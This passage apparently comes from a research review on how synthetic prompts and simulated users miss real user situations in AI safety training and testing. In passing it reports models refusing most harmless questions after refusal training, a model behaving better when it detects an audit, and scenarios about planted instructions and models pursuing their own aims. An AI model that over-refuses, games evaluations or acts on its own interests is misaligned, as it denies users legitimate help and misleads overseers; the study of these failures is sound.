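| Long conversation, other language | 4% | 0% | Undefined | Unknown |

The unweighted failure rate is 0.062 percent. Weighting raises it to 0.1 percent, the correct figure for the first three cells. Weighting also reduces precision, since a million unequally weighted prompts give an estimate about as precise as 530,000 equally weighted ones would, but this matters little with a sample this large.

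With the fourth cell, long conversations in other languages, empty, the weighted rate describes only 96 percent of the population. If the model fails in 5 percent of them, the true failure rate is 0.296 percent, and weighting has removed about a sixth of the original error.

The developer could fill the empty cell with a guess. Borrowing the rate for long English conversations gives an overall rate of 0.102 percent, and borrowing the rate for single messages in other languages gives 0.107 percent. Length triples the failure rate in English, and a change of language multiplies it by 5.4. A more careful guess that applies both multipliers gives 0.81 percent for the empty cell and 0.128 percent overall, which is still less than half the true rate. According to *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018), such extrapolation can rest only on subjective belief, because the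 sample has no evidence about units that could never enter it.

Weights can work only if the generator sometimes produces the missing situations, even if rarely. Chen and colleagues call the equivalent problem in surveys stochastic undercoverage when people have some chance of being included, and deterministic undercoverage when they have none. A survey of shoppers at local malls has some chance of including each shopper, but a web survey can't include people who never go online.

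A cell can have plenty of prompts and still misrepresent what users write. In one wave of the Household Pulse survey, only 14 percent of respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Weighting raised the share to 39 percent, yet the survey still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. The less educated people who answered may have differed from those who did not. Similarly, the 20,000 single messages in other languages in the prompt table might all be polite, correctly spelled Spanish. Giving them a weight of 5 would increase their influence but would not make them more like what users write.

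Weighting fails worst when the outcome itself determines what is missing. Schnell, Noack and Torregroza (2017) studied web surveys that people in poor health may be less likely to answer, and note that no standard weighting method corrects for this. A generator would create the same problem if it avoided the messages that models handle badly. Even national censuses rely on assumptions about the people they miss. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026), which develops weights for Uruguay's 2023 census, assumes that these people resemble similar households nearby, and says that the weights reduce undercoverage error but don't eliminate it.

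Correcting the error from an empty cell requires new data. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) states that correcting undercoverage requires another source of information on the missing units, and Chen and colleagues propose a follow-up sample that measures the outcome directly. If the developer collected 1,000 real long conversations in other languages and the model failed in 50 of them, the estimated failure rate for the whole population would be 0.296 percent, plus or minus about 0.06 percentage points. Those 1,000 conversations would correct more of the error than reweighting the million prompts did.

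A developer knows to collect prompts for a missing situation only if the table has a row for it. *NodeSyn* (2026) describes a method that builds safety test prompts from a three-level taxonomy and labels each prompt with what it is meant to test. These labels make it easy to sort prompts into cells and find the empty cells. But if the taxonomy had no category for long conversations, the table would have no row for them, and its population shares would still add up to 100 percent.

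## How do prompt generators leave situations out?

Suppose a man swallows his wife's heart tablets by mistake and types "took wrong pills feel funny" to the pharmacy's AI assistant. The developer's prompt set may contain no case like his because the generator's starting material never leads to one, because the model that writes the prompts rarely produces one even when the material allows it, or because a filter deletes it afterwards.

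### Seeds, personas, topics and documents

In Self-Instruct (2022), a language model reads a few example tasks, called seeds, and writes more like them. The Alpaca dataset (2023) grew from 175 seeds to 52,000 instructions, about 300 per seed. Zhu, Xu and colleagues argue in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (2025) that methods of this kind stay close to the patterns in their seeds. The man with the wrong tablets is unlikely to appear unless a seed already involves a person in trouble.

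Evol-Instruct, the method behind the WizardLM models, has a language model rewrite existing prompts to make them more complicated. The new prompts are harder but mostly cover the same subjects, and the rewriting tends to remove bad writing. After a few rounds, the man's five words would have become a detailed question about drug interactions.

Persona Hub (2024) varied the imagined writer of each prompt. Its developers used a language model to infer about a billion personas from web pages, and a generator can write a prompt in the voice of each. But Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that ad hoc ways of writing personas introduce systematic biases. They studied simulated populations, not training prompts, and found that these biases can make simulation results differ greatly from real-world outcomes.

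Newer methods control who is on the list. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes drawing each persona's age, gender, education, occupation, region and income from census data, so that the combinations occur in realistic proportions. A language model then fills in the rest. *Persona Generators* (2026) aims to cover the full range of possible people instead of reproducing the average ones. It warns that this brings out hostile and antisocial personas that models normally suppress, and suggests that developers can filter them out early. Doing so for safety training also removes the hostile customers. Both methods
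 generate people, so the language model still has to come up with their situations. Census data can supply the man's age and job, but not the tablets.

The pharmacy's list of 200 medicines is a topic list. A longer list adds variety, but not necessarily the variety that was missing. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built seven sets of 30,000 short stories from topic lists of different lengths. Models trained on the more varied sets predicted real stories better, but all of them did worse than a model trained on real stories. The generated stories also differed more from the real ones as variety increased. KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, was 2.45 for the least varied set and 3.02 for the most varied. A longer topic list may therefore add overcoverage as well as fill gaps.

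Since 2025, large instruction sets have often started from documents. For SynthQuestions, the million-prompt dataset in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, a language model is given a web page, invents a user with a reason to ask something, and writes that user's request. In one published example, the page is the abstract of a medical paper on thyroid samples, which notes that more than 20 percent of people have a thyroid nodule that can be felt by hand. The model made the user a medical researcher designing a diagnostic tool rather than someone who had just found a lump.

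In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) instead generated pretraining data from real queries. They turned about 18 million queries into templates with blanks, then filled the blanks from web documents. The method uses a template only when the document contains both the missing details and the answer. This works for factual questions, but it leaves out questions like "should I tell my wife I took her tablets?" because no web page contains the answer.

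One line in the generator's instructions can also narrow the frame. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates safety tests from existing attack prompts and reports of real AI incidents. One of its generator prompts asks for direct requests of one to three sentences, without roleplay, hypothetical framing or social engineering, on the grounds that real users write concisely. The man's message fits these rules, but a 600-word message persuading the model that the user is a nurse does not.

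### Generation from a written policy

Alignment developers now often start from a policy that describes how the model should behave. *SpecAlign* draws eight to 13 rules at random from an annotated policy and has several model agents write a prompt that involves those rules. The prompts can therefore combine rules in ways that nobody thought of, but a situation that no rule mentions can appear only by accident.

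*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) combines a policy with 12 subject domains and three threats: a malicious user, misleading instructions in material the model reads, and a model with its own aims. The generating model first writes short contrasts between good and bad conduct, without any setting, then places each in one domain, so a contrast between admitting and hiding a mistake might appear in engineering but never in health. Each of the 935 resulting scenarios is the starting point for up to eight pairs of prompts.

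This set is unlikely to include the man with the wrong tablets, even though health is one of its domains. He isn't malicious, nobody has planted instructions, and the model has nothing to gain. The prompts also describe a dilemma and ask the model what it would do and why, whereas he would just ask for help. The domains came from an earlier list, which was adapted from the dataset in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). That dataset covered law, but none of SIGMA's 12 headings does.

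Kutasov and colleagues describe a more detailed example, the "difficult advice" pipeline, from a company that trains its products this way. The pipeline produces conversations in which a user asks Claude for advice and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight.

| Step | What happens | Users who could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developers divide Claude's constitution into sections | People whose problem falls under no section |
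| 2 | Claude invents scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult, moderately high-stakes problem | People with a trivial question, or an emergency |
| 3 | Claude drafts the prompt | People who write in ways that Claude rarely does |
| 4 | Claude reviews the prompt, with guidance on improving it | People whose real messages look like bad imitations |
| 5 | Claude answers, with extra instructions to follow the constitution | Nobody, unless Claude misreads the request |
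| 6 | Claude rewrites the answer, with the relevant section in view | Nobody, because rewriting keeps the prompt |

The fuller account in the appendix shows an even earlier restriction. The developers first give the model a summary of the behaviour that worries them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The model then lists principles from the constitution that seem relevant, several types of prompt for each principle, and a scenario for each type. Parts of the constitution unrelated to that behaviour may produce no prompts.

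Step 4 shows how hard it is to make prompts more realistic without excluding some real users. The guidance lists faults in the drafted users: they say "Hi there", introduce themselves by name, explain too much and organize their messages too well. Removing these habits probably brings the prompts closer to most real messages, but it also excludes people who do write this way, such as a retired teacher who writes to a chatbot as she would write a letter. In a transcript that Kutasov and colleagues picked at random, the security architect of a regional power grid gives no greeting but still sets out his problem in four orderly paragraphs.

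The dataset's developers wanted examples of ethical reasoning that would carry over to very different situations. They never meant it to include every kind of user, so these omissions don't make it a failure.

### Why generators repeat themselves

In a related pipeline that writes training documents, Anthropic tells Claude never to use seven common names, including Chen, Sarah and Emily, to avoid repetition. The ban doesn't address Claude's underlying tendency to repeat names.

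*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa et al., 2025) measured this tendency by comparing two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, a base model that had only been pretrained and an instruct model that had also been post-trained. Given three examples, each model wrote 500 messages for Usenet newsgroups, an early form of internet forum, and chose the newsgroups itself. The instruct model covered 14 of the dataset's 20 newsgroups, while the base model covered 19, missing only talk.religion.misc.

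If the instruct model was choosing evenly among the newsgroups, chance cannot explain the six gaps. Each newsgroup would have a 5 percent chance of being chosen for each message, and the probability of missing a particular one in 500 messages would be less than one in 100 billion. But the model may still produce the missing topics rarely. A newsgroup that it chose 0.5 percent of the time would be absent from about 8 percent of 500-message runs.

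One explanation is typicality bias, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a systematic preference for familiar text among the people who compare a model's answers. A small preference can have a large effect. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning from human preferences, the trained model writes text y with a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here p(y) is the probability before this training, r(y) is the reward, and β controls how closely the model has to stay to its starting point. Suppose that several texts are equally good, but that the reward includes a bonus for familiarity, α log p(y). The new probability is then proportional to

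p(y)^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, training squares every probability and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose that before this training, five kinds of pharmacy customer made up 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1 percent of the prompts. After squaring and rescaling, their shares are about 69, 25, 6, 0.4 and 0.03 percent. The rarest kind stays in the frame but falls from 100 prompts in 10,000 to about three.

Typicality bias may not be the whole cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that traced the loss of variety to preference training. Supervised fine-tuning preserved variety. After alignment, between 40 and 79 percent of the questions in one test drew answers that all had the same meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found a less regular pattern in two lines of models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages. Instruct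 lost most of its variety in preference training, but Think had already lost it in supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. A third line, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept a median of 94 percent of the base model's variety. So a developer can't assume that two instruct models will be equally repetitive.

Using generators from several companies might help, unless they all produce similar output. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) concluded that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, nearly all the models asked for a metaphor about time produced a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers and a weaver in only 13.6 percent, but there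 were also 35 other comparisons, most of them rare.

Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the original measure of similarity. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas scored above the threshold for convergence, because answers to the same request share a subject and a format. Pairs in the original study exceeded the threshold two or three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither study collected answers from people, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real.

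For a prompt set, the rare comparisons matter most. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. This suggests that asking for a list brings out ideas that repeated single requests miss. However, five of the 15 models wrote most of those lists, so the difference may come from the models. Verbalized sampling uses the same idea. The developer asks for several answers with a probability for each, then draws one according to those probabilities.

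Zhu, Asawa and colleagues tested simpler instructions on GPT-4o. They measured the average similarity between generated texts, where a lower score means more variety.

| Method | Emails | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one text at a time | 0.574 | 0.427 |
| GPT-4o, with personas | 0.580 | 0.308 |
| GPT-4o, several texts in one answer | 0.363 | 0.347 |
| Llama base model | 0.350 | 0.313 |

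Personas did not make the emails more varied. They made the maths problems look much more varied, but mostly by changing the incidental details. Asking for several texts at once brought GPT-4o close to the base model in variety on both tasks.

Base models follow instructions poorly. On a coding task, the Llama base model's output was less varied than the instruct model's because it copied phrases from its examples. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues therefore used the base model to write a first draft and the instruct model to correct it while keeping the idea. A small model trained on maths problems made this way scored 29.8 percent on a standard test, compared with 17.8 percent for one trained on the instruct model's problems. They did not try the method on safety prompts, where the instruct model might also remove spelling mistakes and signs of panic.

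Other methods look for gaps and write prompts to fill them. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, has a planning step that separates combinations of function and domain that have no scenarios yet from those whose scenarios are too alike and need a different story. *Qwen-Scope* finds safety-related features in the model that existing prompts rarely activate, then writes prompts to activate them. Both depend on an inventory, of combinations or of features, which can have gaps like any taxonomy.

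### What filters remove

Filtering often starts before generation, when developers choose their seeds. For SynthQuestions, Zhu, Xu and colleagues collected 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets. They discarded those not in English and kept only the user's first message. They also grouped messages with a similarity above 0.85 and kept one from each group. After this and some other cleaning, 690,000 messages remained.

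Removing duplicates reduces overcoverage, but messages with nearly the same wording can need opposite answers. A similarity filter would probably treat "My doctor said to double the dose" and "My doctor said not to double the dose" as duplicates. Zhang and colleagues build such pairs on purpose. In one pair, a project leader allows an assistant to keep some old data in the first prompt and allows only a single analysis in the second, while the rest of the prompt stays the same. A similarity filter would tend to delete one prompt from each pair, which would remove the contrast the model was supposed to learn.

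Quality filters favor people who write specific, technically accurate messages. A language model scored the 690,000 messages on seven criteria, including specificity, problem-solving and technical accuracy, and only the 29,000 with full marks, about 4 percent, became seeds. "Took wrong pills feel funny" would have failed on specificity alone. The BARE experiments suggest that model judges may also mistake unusual messages for bad ones. When GPT-4o had to pick the worst of four texts, three real and one generated, in some cases it picked a real one more often than chance. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues attribute this to less common entries in the real data, which can look wrong beside a generated text that follows the usual pattern.

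Some filtering is worthwhile. In SIGMA, a pair of prompts must pass checks for consistency, agreement with the policy and difficulty, and the model revises pairs that fail. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the first drafts instead, the rate of misconduct in a test of email agents rose from 9.0 to 20.3 percent. But the difficulty check accepts a pair only if the model gets at least one of its two prompts wrong. This makes sense for training, though it would exaggerate the failure rate if the same prompts were used as a test.

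Harm filters remove the situations that matter most for alignment. Patel and colleagues deleted harmful queries before making their templates. A safety classifier flagged 4.32 percent of SynthQuestions, mostly requests for specialized advice, and its developers said they would remove potentially harmful content before release. This filtering is reasonable for a general instruction set, but a developer who reuses the set for safety training will find few conversations where safety is at stake.

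### When no acceptable answer exists

Supervised fine-tuning needs an answer for every prompt. SIGMA samples 16 answers and drops the prompt if none of them fully complies with the policy. The dropped prompts are by definition the ones the model did worst on, so removing them can cause coverage bias.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured how large this loss can be. They wanted to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They gave it 40,293 harmful prompts with an instruction to refuse, and a second model checked the responses. Qwen3-8B failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 8,009 prompts (19.88 percent). The usual procedure would discard these prompts, which the researchers call the drop set, although these may be the hardest examples.

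López-Ávila and colleagues tried two repairs. Escalate retries each failed prompt with progressively stronger instructions, and it left only 79 prompts, or 0.20 percent, without a refusal. Graft attaches a general refusal borrowed from a different prompt. It takes less compute and leaves no gaps, but it doesn't teach the model why the particular request was a problem. They do not claim that either repair trains a safer model than dropping the prompts, so the value of recovering them remains unproven.

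The results on harmless prompts are clearer. After training on the Escalate refusals alone, the model refused 84.75 percent of the harmful political requests in a test, up from 9.47 percent. Its rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.26 to 0.14 percent. But it also refused 74 percent of the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe questions that contain alarming words, up from 2 percent before training. With no examples of harmless requests, the model had learned to refuse most requests that looked dangerous, and testing it only on harmful prompts would not have revealed this.

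Adding harmless prompts reduced these refusals, and reduced them more when Qwen3-8B wrote the answers itself. A model trained on the unrepaired refusals and about 5,000 harmless prompts with answers from an outside dataset rejected 15.2 percent of the XSTest questions. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own answers to almost the same prompts, the figure was 5.2 percent. By the end of training, two runs with self-written answers averaged 3.0 percent on XSTest but gave unsafe answers to 20.6 percent of the general harmful requests, not far below the untrained model's 26.3 percent. Much of the apparent improvement in general safety seems to have come from refusing indiscriminately.

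Harmless prompts close to the boundary with harmful ones worked better for questions near that boundary. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject, such as a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy and a request to argue that its enforcement was malicious. Adding 4,986 of the harmless prompts to the refusal data cut the refusal rate for new harmless questions of this kind from 32.9 to 4.2 percent, but it also cut the rate for their harmful counterparts from 91.9 to 87.7 percent. All these results concern one topic and mostly one small model, and other language models graded them.

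To prevent needless refusals, the team also generated 12,175 prompts that contained alarming words but were meant to be harmless, such as questions about morphine in a chemistry course. The checking model rejected 157 of them as harmful. It rejected 0.8 percent of those that relied on words with two meanings, 3.5 percent of those with political metaphors and 6.3 percent of those written as satire or commentary, although the last figure is only six of 95 prompts. Some of the rejected prompts may have been harmful. If they weren't, the filter removed satire and commentary at eight times the rate of prompts with double meanings, such as questions about shooting in a video game, and a model trained on the remaining prompts would have fewer chances to learn that satire is allowed.

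## How do synthetic prompts differ from what real users write?

A student who wants to know when exams finish might ask a university's chatbot "Session end date?" A language model that invents student questions from the university's web pages is more likely to ask what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester. The two questions differ in both wording and what the student needs. Wording is part of a user situation, but it's useful to consider it separately because a developer can fix it by rewriting the prompts, whereas rewriting won't help if no prompt asks about exam dates.

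### Students' questions and generated ones

Both questions come from *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026), a study of a chatbot at Warsaw University of Technology. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation: it searches a set of documents, and a language model writes an answer from the results. Kucia and Gawlik had Google's Gemini Notebook, on its default settings, write 1,851 questions from the documents. They also surveyed students about what they had recently needed to know, and got 322 questions from 89 people. The study evaluates retrieval, not alignment training, but it compares a synthetic set with an independent reference set in unusual detail.

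| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Share in the three largest categories | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| Number of source pages | 165 | 53 |
| Share answered by the three most-used pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| No single static page with the answer | 0% | 49% |

Students asked mostly about a few practical matters, while the generator spread its questions across the documents. Class schedules made up 27.0 percent of the students' questions and 8.3 percent of the generated ones. Questions about internships were four times as common in the generated set, and questions about thesis procedures were five times as common.

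Questions about the academic calendar made up 7.5 percent of the students' questions but none of the 1,851 generated ones, even though the calendar page contained the answers to more student questions than any other page. If the generated questions were independent, the generator's true rate for this category is probably below 0.16 percent, which is either undercoverage or very close to it.

The last row of the table matters most for alignment. Of the 322 student questions, 157 had no single page to check an answer against, because they needed personal details or live information, or were too vague. The generated set had no such questions because the generator started from documents that contained the answers. A chatbot should often respond to these questions by asking for more detail, admitting that it doesn't know or referring the student to a person, and the generated set can't test any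 of these responses. The problem was worst for the topics students asked about most. Only 47 percent of their questions about class schedules, and 30 percent of those about syllabi and electives, had a single static source.

Kucia and Gawlik also checked whether the difference between the sets could be an accident of their sizes. They measured it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two lists of category shares, P and Q, with their average, M:

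JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 bits if the shares are identical and 1 bit if the lists have no category in common. The generated and student sets were 0.203 bits apart. Kucia and Gawlik then drew 165 generated questions at random, compared them with the full generated set, and repeated this 1,000 times. Sample size alone produced an average divergence of 0.016 bits, and 95 percent of the draws fell between 0.007 and 0.031. The 322 student questions are not fully independent, since many students contributed several, but this is unlikely to explain a divergence more than 12 times that average.

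The divergence doesn't distinguish a missing category from one with the wrong share. The missing calendar questions and the underrepresented schedule questions each contribute about 0.038 bits, but a developer could correct the share of schedule questions by reweighting and could not do the same for the missing calendar questions. Generating more questions would not have helped much either, because a random sample of 165 questions already included 93 percent of the categories in the full generated set, and the rest mainly added more pages.

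The differences affected the test results. The chatbot's search put the right page among its top five results for 82 to 90 percent of the generated questions, depending on the search method, but for only 53 to 55 percent of the student questions that had a source page. Returning the five most requested pages for every student question would have scored 54.5 percent. The search method that scored highest on the generated questions was also the slowest, and it had no advantage on the students' questions.

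The mix of topics cannot explain all of this drop, because it persisted within six of the seven largest categories the two sets shared. Some of it probably comes from wording. Class schedules were the exception, because a student's one-word question easily matched the main schedule page while the generated questions were needlessly complicated. However, people may write more briefly in a survey than to a chatbot, so the difference in length may be smaller in real use.

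### Making the wording shorter

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) compared 1,000 real queries from the search logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia with 1,000 that GPT-5.2 wrote from the encyclopedia's articles. An older model then rewrote the synthetic queries as short keyword phrases and, separately, as conversational questions.

The encyclopedia's question-answering system declines to answer when its search finds nothing. Hussain and Nielbo examined how often the system needs a language model to enrich a query before searching, a step that is slow and expensive. More than 90 percent of the synthetic queries needed this help, compared with 27.8 percent of real queries. They call the difference the "Coverage Illusion".

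The two percentages appear to measure different things. The 27.8 percent is the share of real queries for which the best ordinary search found no sources. For the synthetic keyword phrases, searches assisted by a language model found sources 93 to 95 percent of the time, and the best of these beat ordinary search by 32.9 percentage points. Ordinary search must therefore have found sources for about 60 percent of the phrases, so the figure comparable to 27.8 percent is about 40 percent.

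However, shortening the queries did not remove the difference. The same help added only 14.2 points on real queries. One real query was "human anatomy", while a synthetic keyword phrase combined impressionism, French painting and nineteenth-century style. The rewriting model had removed the sentence structure but kept the specific request. This suggests that real users were looking for different things from what the synthetic queries requested, but the rewritten phrases also kept some of the original model's vocabulary, so the test doesn't fully separate differences in intent from differences in wording.

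In one study, synthetic questions made the Warsaw chatbot's search look better than it was, while in the other they made the encyclopedia's ordinary search look worse. So a developer who knows only that synthetic prompts are longer than real ones can't tell whether they will make scores too high or too low.

### Reactions that models rarely write

In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua found whole kinds of reaction missing from synthetic text. While building HumanLM, a Stanford model that simulates users, they compared generated and real comments on a Reddit post asking whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives. The generated comments were balanced when the instructions were simple. They took a side when the instructions were better, but gave much the same reasons across many attempts. Real people also mocked the post or analysed why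 Reddit had become so political, and one argued that ignoring politics is a privilege.

These are comments on a public post, not prompts to an assistant, and one post can't show how common each reaction is. In a broader comparison, Wu and Khatua used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to measure how predictable each text was. Comments by GPT-4o mini were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own, while human comments ranged much more widely and were less predictable. This fits the evidence that different models write similar text, but odd spelling can make a comment unpredictable, just as an unusual opinion can.

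The difference also affected training. Wu and Khatua trained one simulator on 10,000 synthetic comments and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same method and computing power. The reward measured how closely the simulator's comments resembled the examples. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic comments and barely moved on the real ones, so a researcher who looked only at the synthetic run would have thought the method worked.

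Real data is not always more varied than synthetic data. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) measured how much users' traits and preferences differed in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat users scored 0.656, within the 0.649 to 0.706 range of three synthetic datasets, partly because many of them only talked about coding. The score rose to 0.737 after the researchers filtered the data and chose users for variety. The advantage of a large collection of real conversations is that it contains unusual users whom researchers can select.

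Developers can also rewrite real data instead of generating prompts from scratch. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), conversations rewritten from real ones were slightly more diverse than the originals, while fully synthetic chats formed several dense clusters away from both.

### Realistic messages in unrealistic conversations

Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested whether better wording could make a whole conversation realistic. Their study, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, is about Petri, an automated agent that plays a user and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another model. A model that detects the test may behave better than it would with a real user.

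The researchers paired opening messages from WildChat with short descriptions of them, then used these pairs to get base models to write a realistic message from any description. They gave one of these generators to Petri as a tool and ran 50 audits for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A judge model saw each audit next to a real conversation with a user in a strange or vulnerable situation, and had to pick out the audit. A perfect imitation would fool the judge half the time. Petri's opening messages fooled it 47 percent of the time with the tool and 23 percent without it, but the tool did not make the full conversations more convincing.

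The judge's reasoning suggests why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7 percent of cases with the tool and 21 percent without it. Even with the tool, it often objected that the conversation followed too neat a story, or that the subject was typical of a safety test. The second objection is weak evidence of a real difference, because harmful subjects also made the judge suspicious in real conversations that it mistook for tests. It rarely objected to a neat story in those conversations. A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, but these suggest that the remaining problem is how the conversation unfolds, which better wording can't fix.

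Other studies compare how people and models approach the same task. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) summarized the task in each of about 1,000 real conversations and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Six of the simulators were general models instructed to play a user, and their averages ranged from 309 to 2,102 words. Their messages also contained more self-disclosure and praised the assistant far more often.

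Even with the same task, simulated users' requests sometimes differed from those of real users. Real people applying for jobs mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit a document, while simulators based on GPT-4o mini produced requests for advice on how to do it. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came closer to real behaviour on most measures. The comparison favoured UserLM because its training data came from WildChat, which also supplied some of the real conversations.

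Simulated users can make an assistant look more capable than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. One simulator, GPT-4o, almost never wrote very short messages and was polite in 49.0 percent of them, compared with 15.3 percent for people. The customer-service agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. The people were also acting, so customers with real money at stake might differ even more from simulators. When the researchers instructed one simulator to avoid the faults they had found, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

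Simulators may still be good enough for ranking assistants. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports that, in maths tutoring and document writing, simulators with detailed user profiles produced ratings that correlated with human judgements at about 0.7. That supports using them to choose between two assistants on such tasks, but not to estimate how often either one fails.

### Users who push back

Simulated users can push back often enough but at the wrong times. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed with an opinion the user had stated. A simulator based on a GPT-6 model wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real one. When real users replied, they pushed back after 20.5 percent of the assistant's disagreements and 8.2 percent of its agreements, while the simulator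 pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases.

The simulator was mainly reacting to whether the assistant was right.

| Assistant's reply | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed, and was correct | 19% | 21% |
| Disagreed, and was incorrect | 24% | 49% |
| Agreed, and was correct | 7% | 16% |
| Agreed, and was incorrect | 12% | 58% |

In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulator that was supposed to play this user argued against it.

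This could weaken training against sycophancy, because a model needs practice at keeping a correct answer when a mistaken user objects, and this simulator objects mostly when the model is wrong. Two other simulators, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did push back more after disagreement than after agreement, but they pushed back after 50 and 43 percent of disagreements, about twice as often as the real users in the same conversations. Language models supplied all of Huang's labels, including those for correctness. When a second model relabelled some of the disagreements, real users' pushback also depended on whether the model was correct, though still less than the simulator's did.

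### Dialect and language

Simulated users represent some groups of people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete shopping tasks with an AI agent. They chose the 18 tasks so that the agent's success rate with simulated users averaged 50 percent. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. For members of this second group aged 55 and over, the rate was 33.4 percent, but there were only 22 of them.

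An average can hide errors that cancel out, so Seshadri and colleagues also measured the gap between simulated and real users at each level of difficulty. The gap averaged 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 18.9 points for both Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulators had no instructions to imitate any of these groups, so the results show whom a generic simulated user fails to represent, but not whether a simulator could write convincingly in a dialect if asked.

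All the tasks were in English. None of the comparisons described here measures how simulated users differ from real speakers of a less-resourced language, such as Quechua or Wolof. That gap may differ from the one for an English dialect, because models have seen far less text in these languages.

### Distressed users and children

Synthetic conversations about distress have too narrow a range of emotions. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang et al., 2026) compared eight synthetic counselling datasets with 1,300 real chats between people in difficulty and trained peer supporters. The most common emotional labels for people seeking help were neutral, gratitude and hope in the real chats, and self-doubt, fear and anxiety in the synthetic ones. When two language models played the two roles, 43.7 percent of conversations never shifted between negative, neutral and positive feeling,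 compared with 0.8 percent of real ones.

Gong and colleagues tried to correct this with more detailed instructions. Signs of recovery had first appeared 26 percent of the way through the synthetic conversations, and the new instructions moved this to 38 percent, closer to the 56 percent in real chats. But the counsellor's actions still did little to predict how the simulated person felt next. This link, measured in bits of information, rose only from 0.001 to 0.002, compared with 0.019 in the real chats. This is a serious gap for safety training because, if the simulated person recovers on schedule whatever the counsellor does, the conversation contains little information about which responses help.

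It is unclear what simulated conversations should be compared with. The supporters in the real chats were human, and people may write differently to an AI. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test that uses simulated at-risk users, warns that therapy transcripts are a poor reference because people are usually more direct with chatbots. It leaves open what to use instead.

There is even less evidence on children. In *Lilo* (2026), children chatted with AI characters meant to be their own age, and several said the characters didn't talk like real children. One girl had used the word "empathetic" and said real classmates would have told her it sounded grown-up. Another child said the characters strongly reminded him of children he knew. These characters were imaginary classmates, not simulated users of an assistant, and there seems to be no direct comparison of simulated and real child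 users.

The simulations may be poor. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that simulators struggle to limit their knowledge when instructed to. Huang similarly told the GPT simulator to use only what the user had shown they knew. The assistant's correctness still affected pushback by 31 points, down from 41 without the instruction.

### Users who return

People who use an assistant for months leave a messy conversation history. Zhang, Liu and August had a language model infer lasting facts about users from real and synthetic histories, and paid people to check the results. The share of facts that the checkers doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for real histories. In most of the doubtful cases, the model had inferred too much from too little evidence, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another case,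 it concluded from a made-up cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience.

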